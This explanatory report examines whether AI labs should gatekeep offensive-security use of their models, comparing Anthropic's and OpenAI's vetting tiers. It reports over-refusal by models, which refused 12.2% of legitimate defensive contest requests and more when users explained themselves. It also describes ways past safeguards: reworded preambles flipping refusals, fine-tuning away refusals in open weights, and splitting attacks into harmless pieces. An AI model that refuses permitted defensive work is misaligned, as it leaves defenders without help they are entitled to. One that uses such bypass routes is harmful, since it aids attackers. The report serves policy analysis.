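# Should AI labs decide who counts as a security professional when their models can perform offensive security work?

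## What offensive security work is and why someone has to decide who may do it

Offensive security work means attacking computer systems, or building the means to attack them, to test or study their defences. Banks, hospitals and software companies pay for it so that they can find and repair flaws before attackers do. The work used to take years of training, and the shortage of trained people limited how much of it anyone could do, whether their aims were honest or not. AI models have loosened that limit. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company's GPT-6 Astra model, released in September 2026, can find previously unknown flaws, even in many well-protected systems, and work out how to exploit them. Given the right tools and access, it can do this without a person guiding each step.

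OpenAI and Anthropic vet people who want to use their models for offensive security work with fewer restrictions. This makes each company a gatekeeper, meaning that it decides who may use a restricted capability. Whether an AI company should hold that position depends a good deal on what the work involves and how much anyone can know about the person asking to do it.

### One flaw in a web server

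A web server is the program that sends a site's pages to visitors' browsers. Suppose one is meant to send files only from a single public folder, but its programmer forgot to check for requests that point outside that folder. A visitor who words a request in a certain way can then get the file that holds the administrators' passwords. The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that someone can use to break its security. A short script that sends that request and saves the password file is an exploit, which is code or a method that uses a vulnerability to gain access or cause an effect. Honest people write exploits too, because a working exploit proves that the flaw is real.

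The maintainer, who looks after the server's source code, adds the missing check and runs the exploit against the new version to see whether it still works. A company that uses the server may pay for a penetration test, in which a tester attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. A red team goes further and imitates real attackers, with the organisation's agreement. It might take the passwords, log in as an administrator and see how soon the staff notice. A bug bounty is an owner's public, standing offer to pay strangers who find and report flaws, with rules about which systems they may touch. Incident response starts after a real thief has broken in. The responders read the server's logs to work out which files the thief took, and may rerun the exploit on a copy of the server to learn what else it could reach.

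All of these people have a use for the exploit, and so does the thief. A capability that serves both defence and attack is dual use, and AI changes the economics of both. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) write that skilled labour was so scarce that attackers either concentrated on a few valuable targets or ran generic automated attacks against thousands. An AI agent, a model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps, can tailor an attack to a small, neglected server that no skilled criminal would have bothered with. Attempts cost so little that most of them can fail and the attacker still profits. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that defenders need offensive agents of their own. The best score they listed on one benchmark of attack generation was 12.5% in February 2026, seven months before OpenAI released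 Astra.

### Why the request does not settle the intent

Suppose a model receives a request for a script that checks whether a certain web server gives out files from outside its public folder. The same words could come from the maintainer checking the patch, a hired tester showing a client the problem, or a thief trying to get the passwords. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives an even shorter example, "find vulnerabilities in my code", which may come before a repair or a break-in.

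A user can add a sentence of explanation, but a thief can type the same sentence. Even so, the added text can change whether a model complies. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) asked three leading models to search a company's cloud storage for files with names like "password" or "key", download them, and erase the last day's logs. The models refused when the request had one preamble but complied when it had another, although the action was identical. Security experts who rated the request thought defenders would seldom have reason to make it.

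Linder and colleagues, most of them at the security company Irregular, would rather judge a request by its technical content. They grade four versions of one task:

- A scan of a private codebase for syntax errors gives an attacker nothing.
- A scan for common security vulnerabilities gives an attacker a little.
- A scan that also writes an exploit for whatever it finds does the main technical work of an attack.
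- A scan that then looks for targets online and runs the exploit against them is close to a whole attack.

The scale helps show how much is at stake, but it cannot identify the thief, because clients also hire penetration testers to do what the third version describes. Linder and colleagues accept that intent "cannot be reliably deduced" from the request alone. An attacker can also split a job into pieces that each look harmless. Linder and colleagues cite GTG-1002, an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, as an example.

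Refusing anything that sounds like an attack also hinders defenders. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests, all legitimate, from a US contest in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of them, counting evasive and uselessly general answers as refusals. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest.

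When students explained that they were on the defending side or that the contest was sanctioned, the models refused 21.8% of their requests, compared with 11.6% when students gave no explanation. When the researchers reworded the requests to remove the explanation, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7%, so the explanation itself, rather than the sensitivity of the tasks, seems to account for most of the gap. The models date from 2024, so these percentages shouldn't be taken to describe current ones. The dilemma remains, though, because a model that acts on such statements will help anyone willing to lie, while one that treats them as suspicious will turn away people who are telling the truth.

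### What makes the work lawful

The law distinguishes a security tester from a thief by whether the system's owner agreed to the test, which is a fact outside the request itself. This permission, given within stated limits, is called authorisation. In the United States and Britain, authorisation, rather than a certificate or job title, usually makes a test lawful.

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization", or exceeds the access they have, and obtains information from it. A person exceeds their access by using it to obtain or alter information they have no right to obtain or alter, so a tester with permission to examine a web server can still break the law by reading the payroll records stored on it. Under the UK Parliament's *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, a person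 can be imprisoned for up to two years for making a computer perform any function with the intent to gain access they know is unauthorised. Access is unauthorised if the person neither has the right to control it nor has consent from someone who does.

The owner's permission determines whether someone can legally try an exploit on a server, so a tester with every certificate in the field but no permission has the same legal problem as a thief.

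In 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, in a policy set out in *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases*. Good faith here means accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, taking care to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to make such systems safer. Someone who finds a flaw and then demands money from the system's owner does not qualify, even if they call it research. The policy restrains only prosecutors, so people who suffer certain kinds of damage or loss can still sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

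Britain may make legal protection for security researchers depend on a credential. The government has promised researchers a defence in court, but sources briefed on its plans in May 2026 described a narrow one in The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*. It would cover only the scanning of internet-facing systems by British nationals whom the UK Cyber Security Council has recognised as professionals, about 300 people in a sector of nearly 70,000. They would have to stop on spotting a vulnerability, so a researcher could note that a web server seems to lack a check but could not fetch a file to prove it. Jen Ellis, who advises the British government on cyber policy, objected that this kind of protection would "criminalise the individual, not the act".

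### Five things a gatekeeper could check

If the text of a request doesn't show whether it should be allowed, a gatekeeper has to look at who sent it. The gatekeeper could check five things.

1. Identity. Identity verification means checking that users are who they claim to be, for example from a government ID. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes banks as the model, since US rules oblige them to form a "reasonable belief" that they know each customer's true identity. A verified name lets the gatekeeper keep out known offenders and gives the police somebody to look for afterwards. It reveals little about a person with no record.

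2. Skill. A certification is a body's statement that a person has passed its examination (OSCP is a common one), and an accreditation is a body's statement that a firm meets its standards. Skilled testers are less likely to crash a client's server by accident, but thieves can pass examinations too.

3. Authorisation for the target. This comes closest to what the law asks. To check it, a gatekeeper would need to see the contract for each job, or proof that the user controls the server in question. OpenAI tells developers that its vetting scheme governs access to the model and does not set the scope of an engagement. Comparing each sensitive action with what the owner approved is left to the customer's own software and staff.

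4. Purpose. A gatekeeper can ask what the work is and whom it serves. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) requires applicants to describe their security work, and the company is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Much of the evidence comes from the applicant, although a firm with a public record is easier to check than a lone researcher.

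5. Conduct over time. Records of use can show what no application form will, such as a tester who starts probing servers that belong to strangers, or a string of harmless-looking requests that add up to an attack. The evidence arrives late, sometimes after the damage. Collecting it also means storing confidential details about clients' weaknesses.

Identity is the easiest of these to check from a distance, but knowing it does little to establish whether the owner gave permission, which is what a court would ask. A gatekeeper that cannot see that permission has to use the other four as substitutes.

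*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a guide for AI developers, recommends that they look beyond whether an applicant has malicious intent and also weigh how much other people depend on the applicant's security work and whether the applicant can handle a powerful tool safely. It criticizes developers for tending to restrict a capability because of what attackers might do with it, without working out which defenders could safely have it. On that view, turning away the maintainer of a very widely used web server is a serious error, even if it is cautious.

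### How developers restrict a hosted model, and why a downloaded one escapes

A hosted model runs on computers that the developer or its cloud partners control. Users send it requests and get answers, so the developer can intervene at several points.

A lab can start by training its model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing passwords. It can also add a safety classifier, a separate system that checks requests or outputs and blocks those it flags as dangerous. Classifiers can also redirect requests instead of blocking them. In early 2026, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company's classifiers sent high-risk traffic to an older model with weaker cyber skills.

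The developer can then vary these restrictions by account. Under a trusted access scheme, the developer gives vetted users fewer refusals or more capable models. Any Anthropic customer may use its generally available models to look for vulnerabilities in their own source code, but the classifiers may interrupt attempts to confirm that an exploit works unless the customer has one of the company's tiers of verified access. The maintainer of the web server could therefore find the missing check without approval, but might need approval to test the repair. Developers can also tighten restrictions for some users. OpenAI trained Astra so that it can refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as high risk.

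Finally, the developer can log what people do and act on what it finds. Anthropic requires participants in its programme to let it retain their data, with some exceptions, so that it can look for misuse, and it may restrict or withdraw their access. Vetted users must still follow the general rules. OpenAI, for example, still forbids them to test systems without authorisation.

None of this binds an open-weight model, whose parameters (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download, run and modify. The classifier stays on the developer's servers, there is no account to suspend, and the developer sees no logs. The trained refusals are the only safeguard that comes with the download, and a user can remove them. As Zhuo and colleagues note, further training on a small set of examples is enough to break them, and the developer has no effective way to update the safeguards in a copy that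 somebody already has.

They go too far in inferring that restricting individual models does little to prevent misuse overall. A thief with a weaker model will find fewer flaws, so restrictions help while the best hosted models can do things that the downloadable ones cannot. But they help only to the extent that the restricted model is more capable than the downloadable ones.

### Who could decide

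By default, the developer decides who may use its model for this work, because it runs the computers. It sees how people use the model and can close an account at once. But it also sells the product, and it may know very little about an applicant in another country.

A government could decide instead. It has criminal records and intelligence that no company can see, and it can make its decisions binding on every developer within its borders. Governments also break into computers, which gives them an interest in who else gets the tools.

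The security profession could decide who qualifies through its certifications and accreditations, and developers could accept its decisions. *Asymmetry by Design* raises the possibility of having a third party vet experts in this way.

Licensing law is stricter because it forbids an activity without the state's permission. An unlicensed tester would break the law even if the owner of the web server had invited the test. The British Act doesn't require a licence for testers or tools, but it makes supplying a program an offence if the supplier believes someone is likely to use it for unauthorised access. Suppliers therefore have to judge their customers themselves, and a court can later decide whether a supplier broke the law.

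*Asymmetry by Design* describes a scheme that avoids much of the need to decide who may use a very capable model. The model's operator, perhaps a government, keeps it almost entirely to itself and attacks other organisations' systems as a service to them. Someone must still confirm that each organisation owns the systems it wants tested.

The remaining possibility is that nobody decides. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, maintainers, testers and thieves can all download them, and the thieves can be prosecuted only afterwards, if the police find them.

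## Anthropic: from Project Glasswing to three tiers of verified access

In April 2026 Anthropic itself chose who could use its strongest cyber model. By October it had published rules under which most people in security work could apply for access. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company decided against a general release of the model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of what it could do to other people's software. On 7 April it gave the model to organisations that maintain widely used systems so they could fix flaws in those systems before attackers had anything as capable.

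### What Mythos Preview could do

Within a few weeks the model had found thousands of vulnerabilities that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. Another had been in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video, for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws so that someone with an ordinary account could take complete control of the machine.

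The Linux result is the most telling because combining several flaws to take control of a machine is much closer to a real attack than finding an old bug. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) point out in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* that a bug's age shows only that nobody had patched it. An old bug may be useless to an attacker, and other people may have known about it privately for years.

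The attempts were also cheap. The campaign that found the OpenBSD flaw took a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. Pesoli and colleagues estimate that each finding cost no more than about $400 to $800, excluding the cost of checking whether it was real.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently and judged it more capable than earlier models. Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs* reports the institute's figures. The model solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises. In three of ten attempts, it completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network, which takes a human professional about 20 hours. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next-best model. AISI had told the model to attack and given it access to vulnerable networks, so the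 results don't show that it could break into a well-defended company.

### The first two hundred organisations

Project Glasswing began with 12 partners, including Anthropic. The others were the Linux Foundation, the bank JPMorganChase and nine technology companies: Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services, Apple, NVIDIA, Cisco, Broadcom, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

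On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, bringing the total to about 200. Many of the new members work in power, water, healthcare and communications. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on the code of each new member could be catastrophic. For most of them, the company estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

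Giving priority to applicants whom many people depend on is a sensible way to ration a scarce tool, but it leaves out nearly everyone. Anthropic accepted that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such capabilities. It also expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, so the head start would be short.

Some public-sector cyber defenders had to wait for access. NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, reportedly got it with the June group (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*, 2026). CISA, the US government's cyber defence agency, received full access at about the same time, two months after Amazon and Microsoft (DiMolfetta, *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*, 2026). The White House had not yet set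 clear terms for CISA's use of the model, so Anthropic may not have caused the delay.

Later in June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class whose safeguards sent risky cyber requests to an older model. It also offered Glasswing members the less restricted Mythos 5. Federal export controls then interrupted access to both models until about 1 July, when the Commerce Department let Anthropic reactivate them (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*).

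On 21 August Anthropic widened the benefits of Mythos 5 without giving out the model itself, by letting enterprise customers run it inside Claude Security, its code-scanning product. Selected partners were preparing to build the model into their own products. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access carries the most risk, because a malicious user can try to steer the model towards an attack. Someone using a scanner gets a list of flaws and suggested patches, and has no way to ask for an exploit.

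### Vulnerabilities found and vulnerabilities fixed

Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found 5,500 more by October. More than 33,000 of these were rated critical or high severity. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher because only some partners answered its survey, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

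Those figures all count flaws found, and an attacker can still use a flaw until the maintainer patches it and users install the patch. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing*. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity, but CyberScoop doesn't report how many it fixed.

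Mozilla had advantages that most projects lack. It ran the model inside its existing testing system, which removed duplicates, tracked each bug and checked the patches before release, and it had engineers to do the work. When an earlier Claude model searched Firefox, Mozilla had to review 112 reports to get 22 accepted vulnerabilities, according to figures collected by Pesoli and colleagues. Volunteers who maintain a small project would struggle to review about five reports for every real flaw.

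The record for open-source software looks much worse. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of findings from its open-source scans, and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares the ledger's entries over time. On 2 November the ledger held 37,966 findings, 217 of them marked as fixed. Over the previous eight weeks, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes. The ledger also listed more than 1,600 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings.

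VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, calls this a staggering failure. The gap between flaws found and flaws fixed is very large, but the comparison overstates it because the larger number includes possible flaws that nobody has confirmed. The 217 fixes are about 4% of the 5,500 flaws that Anthropic had verified by October. The ledger may also lag behind the repairs, since Anthropic updates it in occasional batches. VulnCheck counted 442 entries crediting Anthropic in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger.

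VulnCheck also doubts the quality of the findings. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's free scanner, confirmed six as low-severity flaws, and still had nine to assess. Anthropic claims 94.2% of its findings are genuine. One project isn't enough to establish the overall rate, but curl's results suggest that maintainers may count far fewer reports as vulnerabilities than Anthropic does.

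VulnCheck also argues that the danger was exaggerated, since attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued vulnerabilities. This argument is weaker, because one would also expect a low number if defenders patched the flaws before attackers learned of them.

Outsiders also can't check most of the programme. When Microsoft or Cisco quietly patches its own software, the repair never reaches the ledger, as Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Glasswing*, so outsiders can measure only the open-source part. Pesoli and colleagues call the general problem "measurement opacity". If only a small circle can run a model, other people can't work out how many of its findings are false, how many hours went into checking them or which kinds of project benefited. They also can't tell whether the model reduced the total work of securing software or moved that work to maintainers and left a private backlog.

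They would like developers to report every stage of each campaign, including how many reports were submitted and accepted, how many hours maintainers spent on review, the status of each patch and the cost of runs that found nothing. Developers could publish these as totals without revealing any exploit. Anthropic currently decides who gets the model and compiles most of the figures the public can use to judge that decision.

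When Anthropic (2026) announced a new programme for infrastructure and open-source software on 8 October, it conceded that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". Flaws had become easy to find but were still hard to verify and repair.

### The October rules

Alongside Glasswing, Anthropic had been running a smaller scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, since the spring. It had a single level and reduced restrictions on the company's less capable Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's approval letter to one organisation in September, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), lifted the default blocks on basic penetration testing, red teaming and bug bounty work.

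On 6 October the company merged the two schemes into one programme with three tiers. Its reasoning in Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) is that its public models have to block most cyber work because it is dual use, while defenders still need the strongest tools. Every tier includes Mythos models, and the tier determines how much the safeguards allow. The current rules from Anthropic set these conditions:

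| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, sorting and confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, red teaming, exploit development | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations only | Organisations only |
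| Users | No default limit for organisations; an individual's access covers that person only | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Evidence | Identity check (and business check for organisations), description of the work | The same, plus proof of the team's or firm's record | Authority to test such systems, and details of work that Red Team Access does not allow |
| Security conditions | Multi-factor login; access keys replaced at least every seven days | Phishing-resistant login, frequent key replacement, company accounts and devices, network controls, background checks | The Red Team conditions, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
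| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though reviews are running late | None |

In every tier, Anthropic bans mass destruction of data or devices, attacks that knock a service offline, physical damage, extortion, election interference and anything for which the user states a malicious purpose. The login and key rules for Defense Access become stricter on 15 December.

The step from Defense to Red Team Access matters most. The Hacker News reports that Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 cyber tasks under different levels of access. Without approval, the safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34, as many as it did without safeguards. For offensive work of that kind, safety in the Red Team tier depends almost entirely on whom Anthropic admits and how well it monitors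 them afterwards.

Anthropic monitors members through the data they must let it retain. But an organisation that already has a retention exemption for Mythos or Fable models can keep that exemption when using the programme internally. Anthropic then has less data for detecting a change in that organisation's conduct.

### Three applicants

A lone bug bounty hunter might suspect that a retailer's web server serves files from outside its public folder. To get verified access, the hunter needs a paid account and a government photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and must describe the security work. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Independent bounty research counts as internal use, so it needs no further approval.

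With Defense Access, the hunter can ask the model to help confirm the flaw. Developing exploits requires Red Team Access, which individuals can't apply for. That boundary is awkward because the most convincing way to confirm this flaw is to write a short script that fetches a forbidden file. Anthropic also warns that its safeguards will sometimes block permitted work. A hunter who set up a company and earned a recent CVE credit in its name might meet the evidence requirement for a testing firm, but that does not guarantee approval.

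A two-person penetration testing firm may apply for Red Team Access. The quickest route is a single strong proof in the firm's own name, such as a recent CVE credit or a recognised testing accreditation. Without one, the firm must publish information about its services, supply a redacted contract, report or client reference from the past 12 months, and have been registered for at least a year, however skilled its testers are. Both testers must also hold offensive security certifications such as OSCP, because this route requires at least two certified testers.

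The firm's tier covers only its own systems and independent research, so it needs separate approval for each service it sells to clients. Usually, the firm's staff operate the model and review the results, and the client receives only a finished report or patch. Anthropic aims to decide on such a service in about a week. A firm that starts client work without this approval can lose its place in the programme.

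A bank's red team can apply more easily because large organisations already produce much of what the rules require. The bank can show the cybersecurity section of its annual report or a current security certificate, and give the team's name, leader and approximate size. It can offer a redacted internal test report, public research or the testers' certifications as evidence of skill. If it applies as a critical infrastructure operator, it must also show its listing in a sector registry. The bank needs no second approval because it tests its own systems.

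The bank must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems will approve each test in advance. Of all the rules, this comes closest to what a court would ask, which is whether the test was authorized. But the bank is only making a promise about future tests, and Anthropic doesn't have to see the permission for each one. Anthropic also leaves much of the choice of users to the bank, which can add people from the named team up to the limit of 75 and must run background checks on them.

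If the bank wants to test the system that moves money between banks, it may need Specialized Access. Anthropic reviews every new application for that tier in depth "in collaboration with the US government". A foreign government would therefore be involved in deciding what a bank in Frankfurt may do with the model, even if the owners of every system in the test had agreed. Anthropic says it is working with US officials to make more organisations eligible, including some abroad.

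An honest applicant can also fail because of where it operates. Anthropic considers the local legal environment and the risk that someone will divert the capability to another use or force the organisation to hand over its access. Those risks are real, but testers can do little about their country's laws.

### Kingmaker and competitor

By June, organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* described selective access as a new source of power over the security industry. Security firms have long competed on staff, data and infrastructure, and now they also compete on access to models. Anthropic decides which firms get Mythos, and those firms may find flaws that their rivals miss.

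Some vendors already advertise their approval. An AppSec Santa newsletter (2026) lists an announcement by Ironscales that it was the "First Email Security Vendor Verified" under the programme, and the testing company Escape published a notice of its acceptance. Acceptance shows that a firm met Anthropic's conditions for using a model. It is poor evidence of how well the firm tests, but a customer choosing between vendors could easily take it as an endorsement.

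Early selection also has lasting effects. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, were launch partners in April. Existing Glasswing members move into Specialized Access without new approval for current models, while newcomers must go through the joint review with the US government. Anthropic may have had good reasons to pick those companies, since so many others rely on their software, but the choice gave them six months with a tool most of their competitors couldn't get, and then a place in the most permissive tier.

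Anthropic also sells its own scanner, Claude Security, which could use Mythos 5 from 21 August. When the October rules appeared, other vendors that wanted to build a product on their verified access could only register an interest. Anthropic has since begun accepting applications for defensive products whose customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output, but not for products that let customers prompt it. Its argument that a scanner is safer than direct access explains why some product came before wider access to the model, but not why Anthropic's product came before those of most other vendors, who could have restricted their outputs in the same way. The company could say that it knows its own safeguards best, which is probably true, but it also benefits commercially from that reasoning.

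In the filing for its share offering, Anthropic says it must "balance safety considerations against commercial objectives" and offers no assurance that its "access regimes" will prove adequate, according to CyberScoop's *All the security risks Anthropic is worried about before its IPO* (2026). Companies list even remote risks in such filings, so this is not an admission that Anthropic has decided any application for access on commercial grounds. Neither Axios nor CyberScoop identifies a competitor that Anthropic turned away to protect its own business. Anthropic also gave up sales, at least at first, by holding back Mythos Preview.

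The kingmaker criticism therefore accurately describes Anthropic's position, though there is no proof that the company has abused it. The October rules reduce the problem, because a firm that wants Red Team Access can now read what evidence it needs instead of lobbying for a place. The company still has a lot of discretion in decisions about products and the highest tier.

At the launch of Glasswing, Anthropic suggested that an independent body bringing together companies and governments might, in the medium term, be a "home for continued work on these large-scale cybersecurity projects", meaning joint efforts to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic did not propose that the body should decide who may use the models or hear complaints from those Anthropic refused.

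Anthropic makes those decisions, though the government has a part in Specialized Access. The company may narrow or withdraw a member's access at any time, in its "sole discretion", if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Rejected applicants may reapply after seven days, and the published rules include no appeal to anyone outside the company.

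## OpenAI: identity checks, Daybreak tiers and revoked accounts

On 14 April 2026, a week after Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its chosen partners, OpenAI wrote in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it is not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It promised to admit people by clear, objective criteria such as identity verification, and to automate the process over time so that less depended on its staff. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

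The principle describes the lower part of OpenAI's scheme fairly well. Anyone who meets a list of conditions can apply for help with defensive work, and much of the checking is automatic. OpenAI provides the models most useful to an attacker only to organisations it has reviewed, and the strongest of them only to a smaller group it has approved separately.

### From a pilot to Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals could verify their identity on a web page, and companies could ask their OpenAI representative to cover a whole team. Researchers who wanted a more permissive model could only express interest in an invite-only programme. OpenAI hoped very few users would need to join, since it was still adjusting the classifiers that got in the way of ordinary security work.

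By April OpenAI was expanding the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its general model trained to refuse less and to analyse compiled software without the source code. OpenAI argued against central decisions in the same announcement, but it limited the model to vetted vendors, organisations and researchers, which it presented as a cautious start. Two days later it named participants including US Bank and the security companies SpecterOps and Zscaler.

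OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) gives an example of how the company's access levels differ. A user asks for an exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building web pages. By default, GPT-5.5 refuses or offers something safer, such as a scanner that looks for vulnerable versions. For a user with trusted access, the same model writes the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on. If the user then asks it to run the exploit against a live website, GPT-5.5 declines even with trusted access. The more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber builds a tool for attacking the site and tests it on the practice server.

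The second prompt gives the site's address but no evidence that the user owns it. The address was made up for a demonstration, so nobody was at risk. Still, the level of access OpenAI had given the account made the difference between the refusal and the working tool.

OpenAI released a fuller version of GPT-5.5-Cyber in June, when its *Daybreak* (2026) described an expanding set of security products under the Daybreak name. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported that OpenAI also started a partner programme that lets vetted security companies use its models to protect their customers.

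OpenAI introduced its current tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, on 10 August. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had been running into high refusal rates across the leading models. Blue loosened the safeguards on general models, while Red gave access to models trained for security work, starting with GPT-5.6-Cyber.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives results for the tiers on an internal test of advanced requests, such as getting past a login or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of them. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% by default and 2.0% with Blue access. Blue access therefore added almost nothing for offensive work of this kind, though the test leaves out most of the defensive work that Blue is meant for.

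On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a limited number of Red customers. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders* (2026) reports that the model reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities in Linux and wrote working exploits for 948 of them, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol under the same research setup. OpenAI rates the model's cyber capabilities as Critical, the top level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach that level. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported in September that the company also limited Astra's most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers.

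### What each tier unlocks now

The current rules from OpenAI work model by model:

| Models | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user belongs to an organisation approved for Red | Fewer refusals |
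| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

OpenAI recommends Blue for sorting vulnerabilities, reviewing code, analysing malware, responding to incidents and testing patches. Red is for advanced, authorised security assessments and vulnerability research. Neither tier removes every safeguard, and the reduced refusals take effect only after users switch them on.

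As the table shows, the newest models on which independent researchers can get fewer refusals are GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. On every model released since, a researcher who has passed all of OpenAI's checks for individuals faces the same safeguards as someone who has passed none. OpenAI says it is working to extend reduced refusals on Astra to Blue. Until it does, individual approval becomes a little less useful with each new general model on which OpenAI reserves reduced refusals for Red.

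### What OpenAI checks

An individual who wants Blue access must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan, live in a region where OpenAI offers the scheme, and verify their identity. The help pages for Daybreak do not list which identity documents OpenAI accepts. Users describe an ID check run by Persona, an outside verification company, in *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a thread on OpenAI's forum.

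Individuals also need a hardware security key, a small device that must be present when they log in. A passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager does not count. Mitchell (2026), in *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for cyber access*, reported that members without a key by 1 September would drop back to default access. OpenAI later moved the deadline to 1 October. Because an approved researcher's account unlocks the capability, a stolen password is a real danger. The key makes it much harder to take over an account this way, but it does not stop approved researchers from misusing their own access.

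An administrator applies on an organisation's behalf. OpenAI may ask about the organisation, its security capabilities and the work it wants to do. It then weighs identity and trust, risk, the intended use, and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Buying a contract does not guarantee approval.

That last factor is hard to reconcile with objective criteria, because a two-person testing firm cannot tell how much it would have to strengthen the ecosystem to qualify. Anthropic's October rules at least specify which proofs count. There are still good reasons to favour an applicant whose work protects many other people, and *Asymmetry by Design* recommends doing so.

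To be approved for GPT-6 Cyber, an organisation must also complete a security setup and, if it connects its own software to the model, list the network addresses it will use. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* that the new safeguards also include more frequent check-ins with OpenAI when someone requests a high-risk action.

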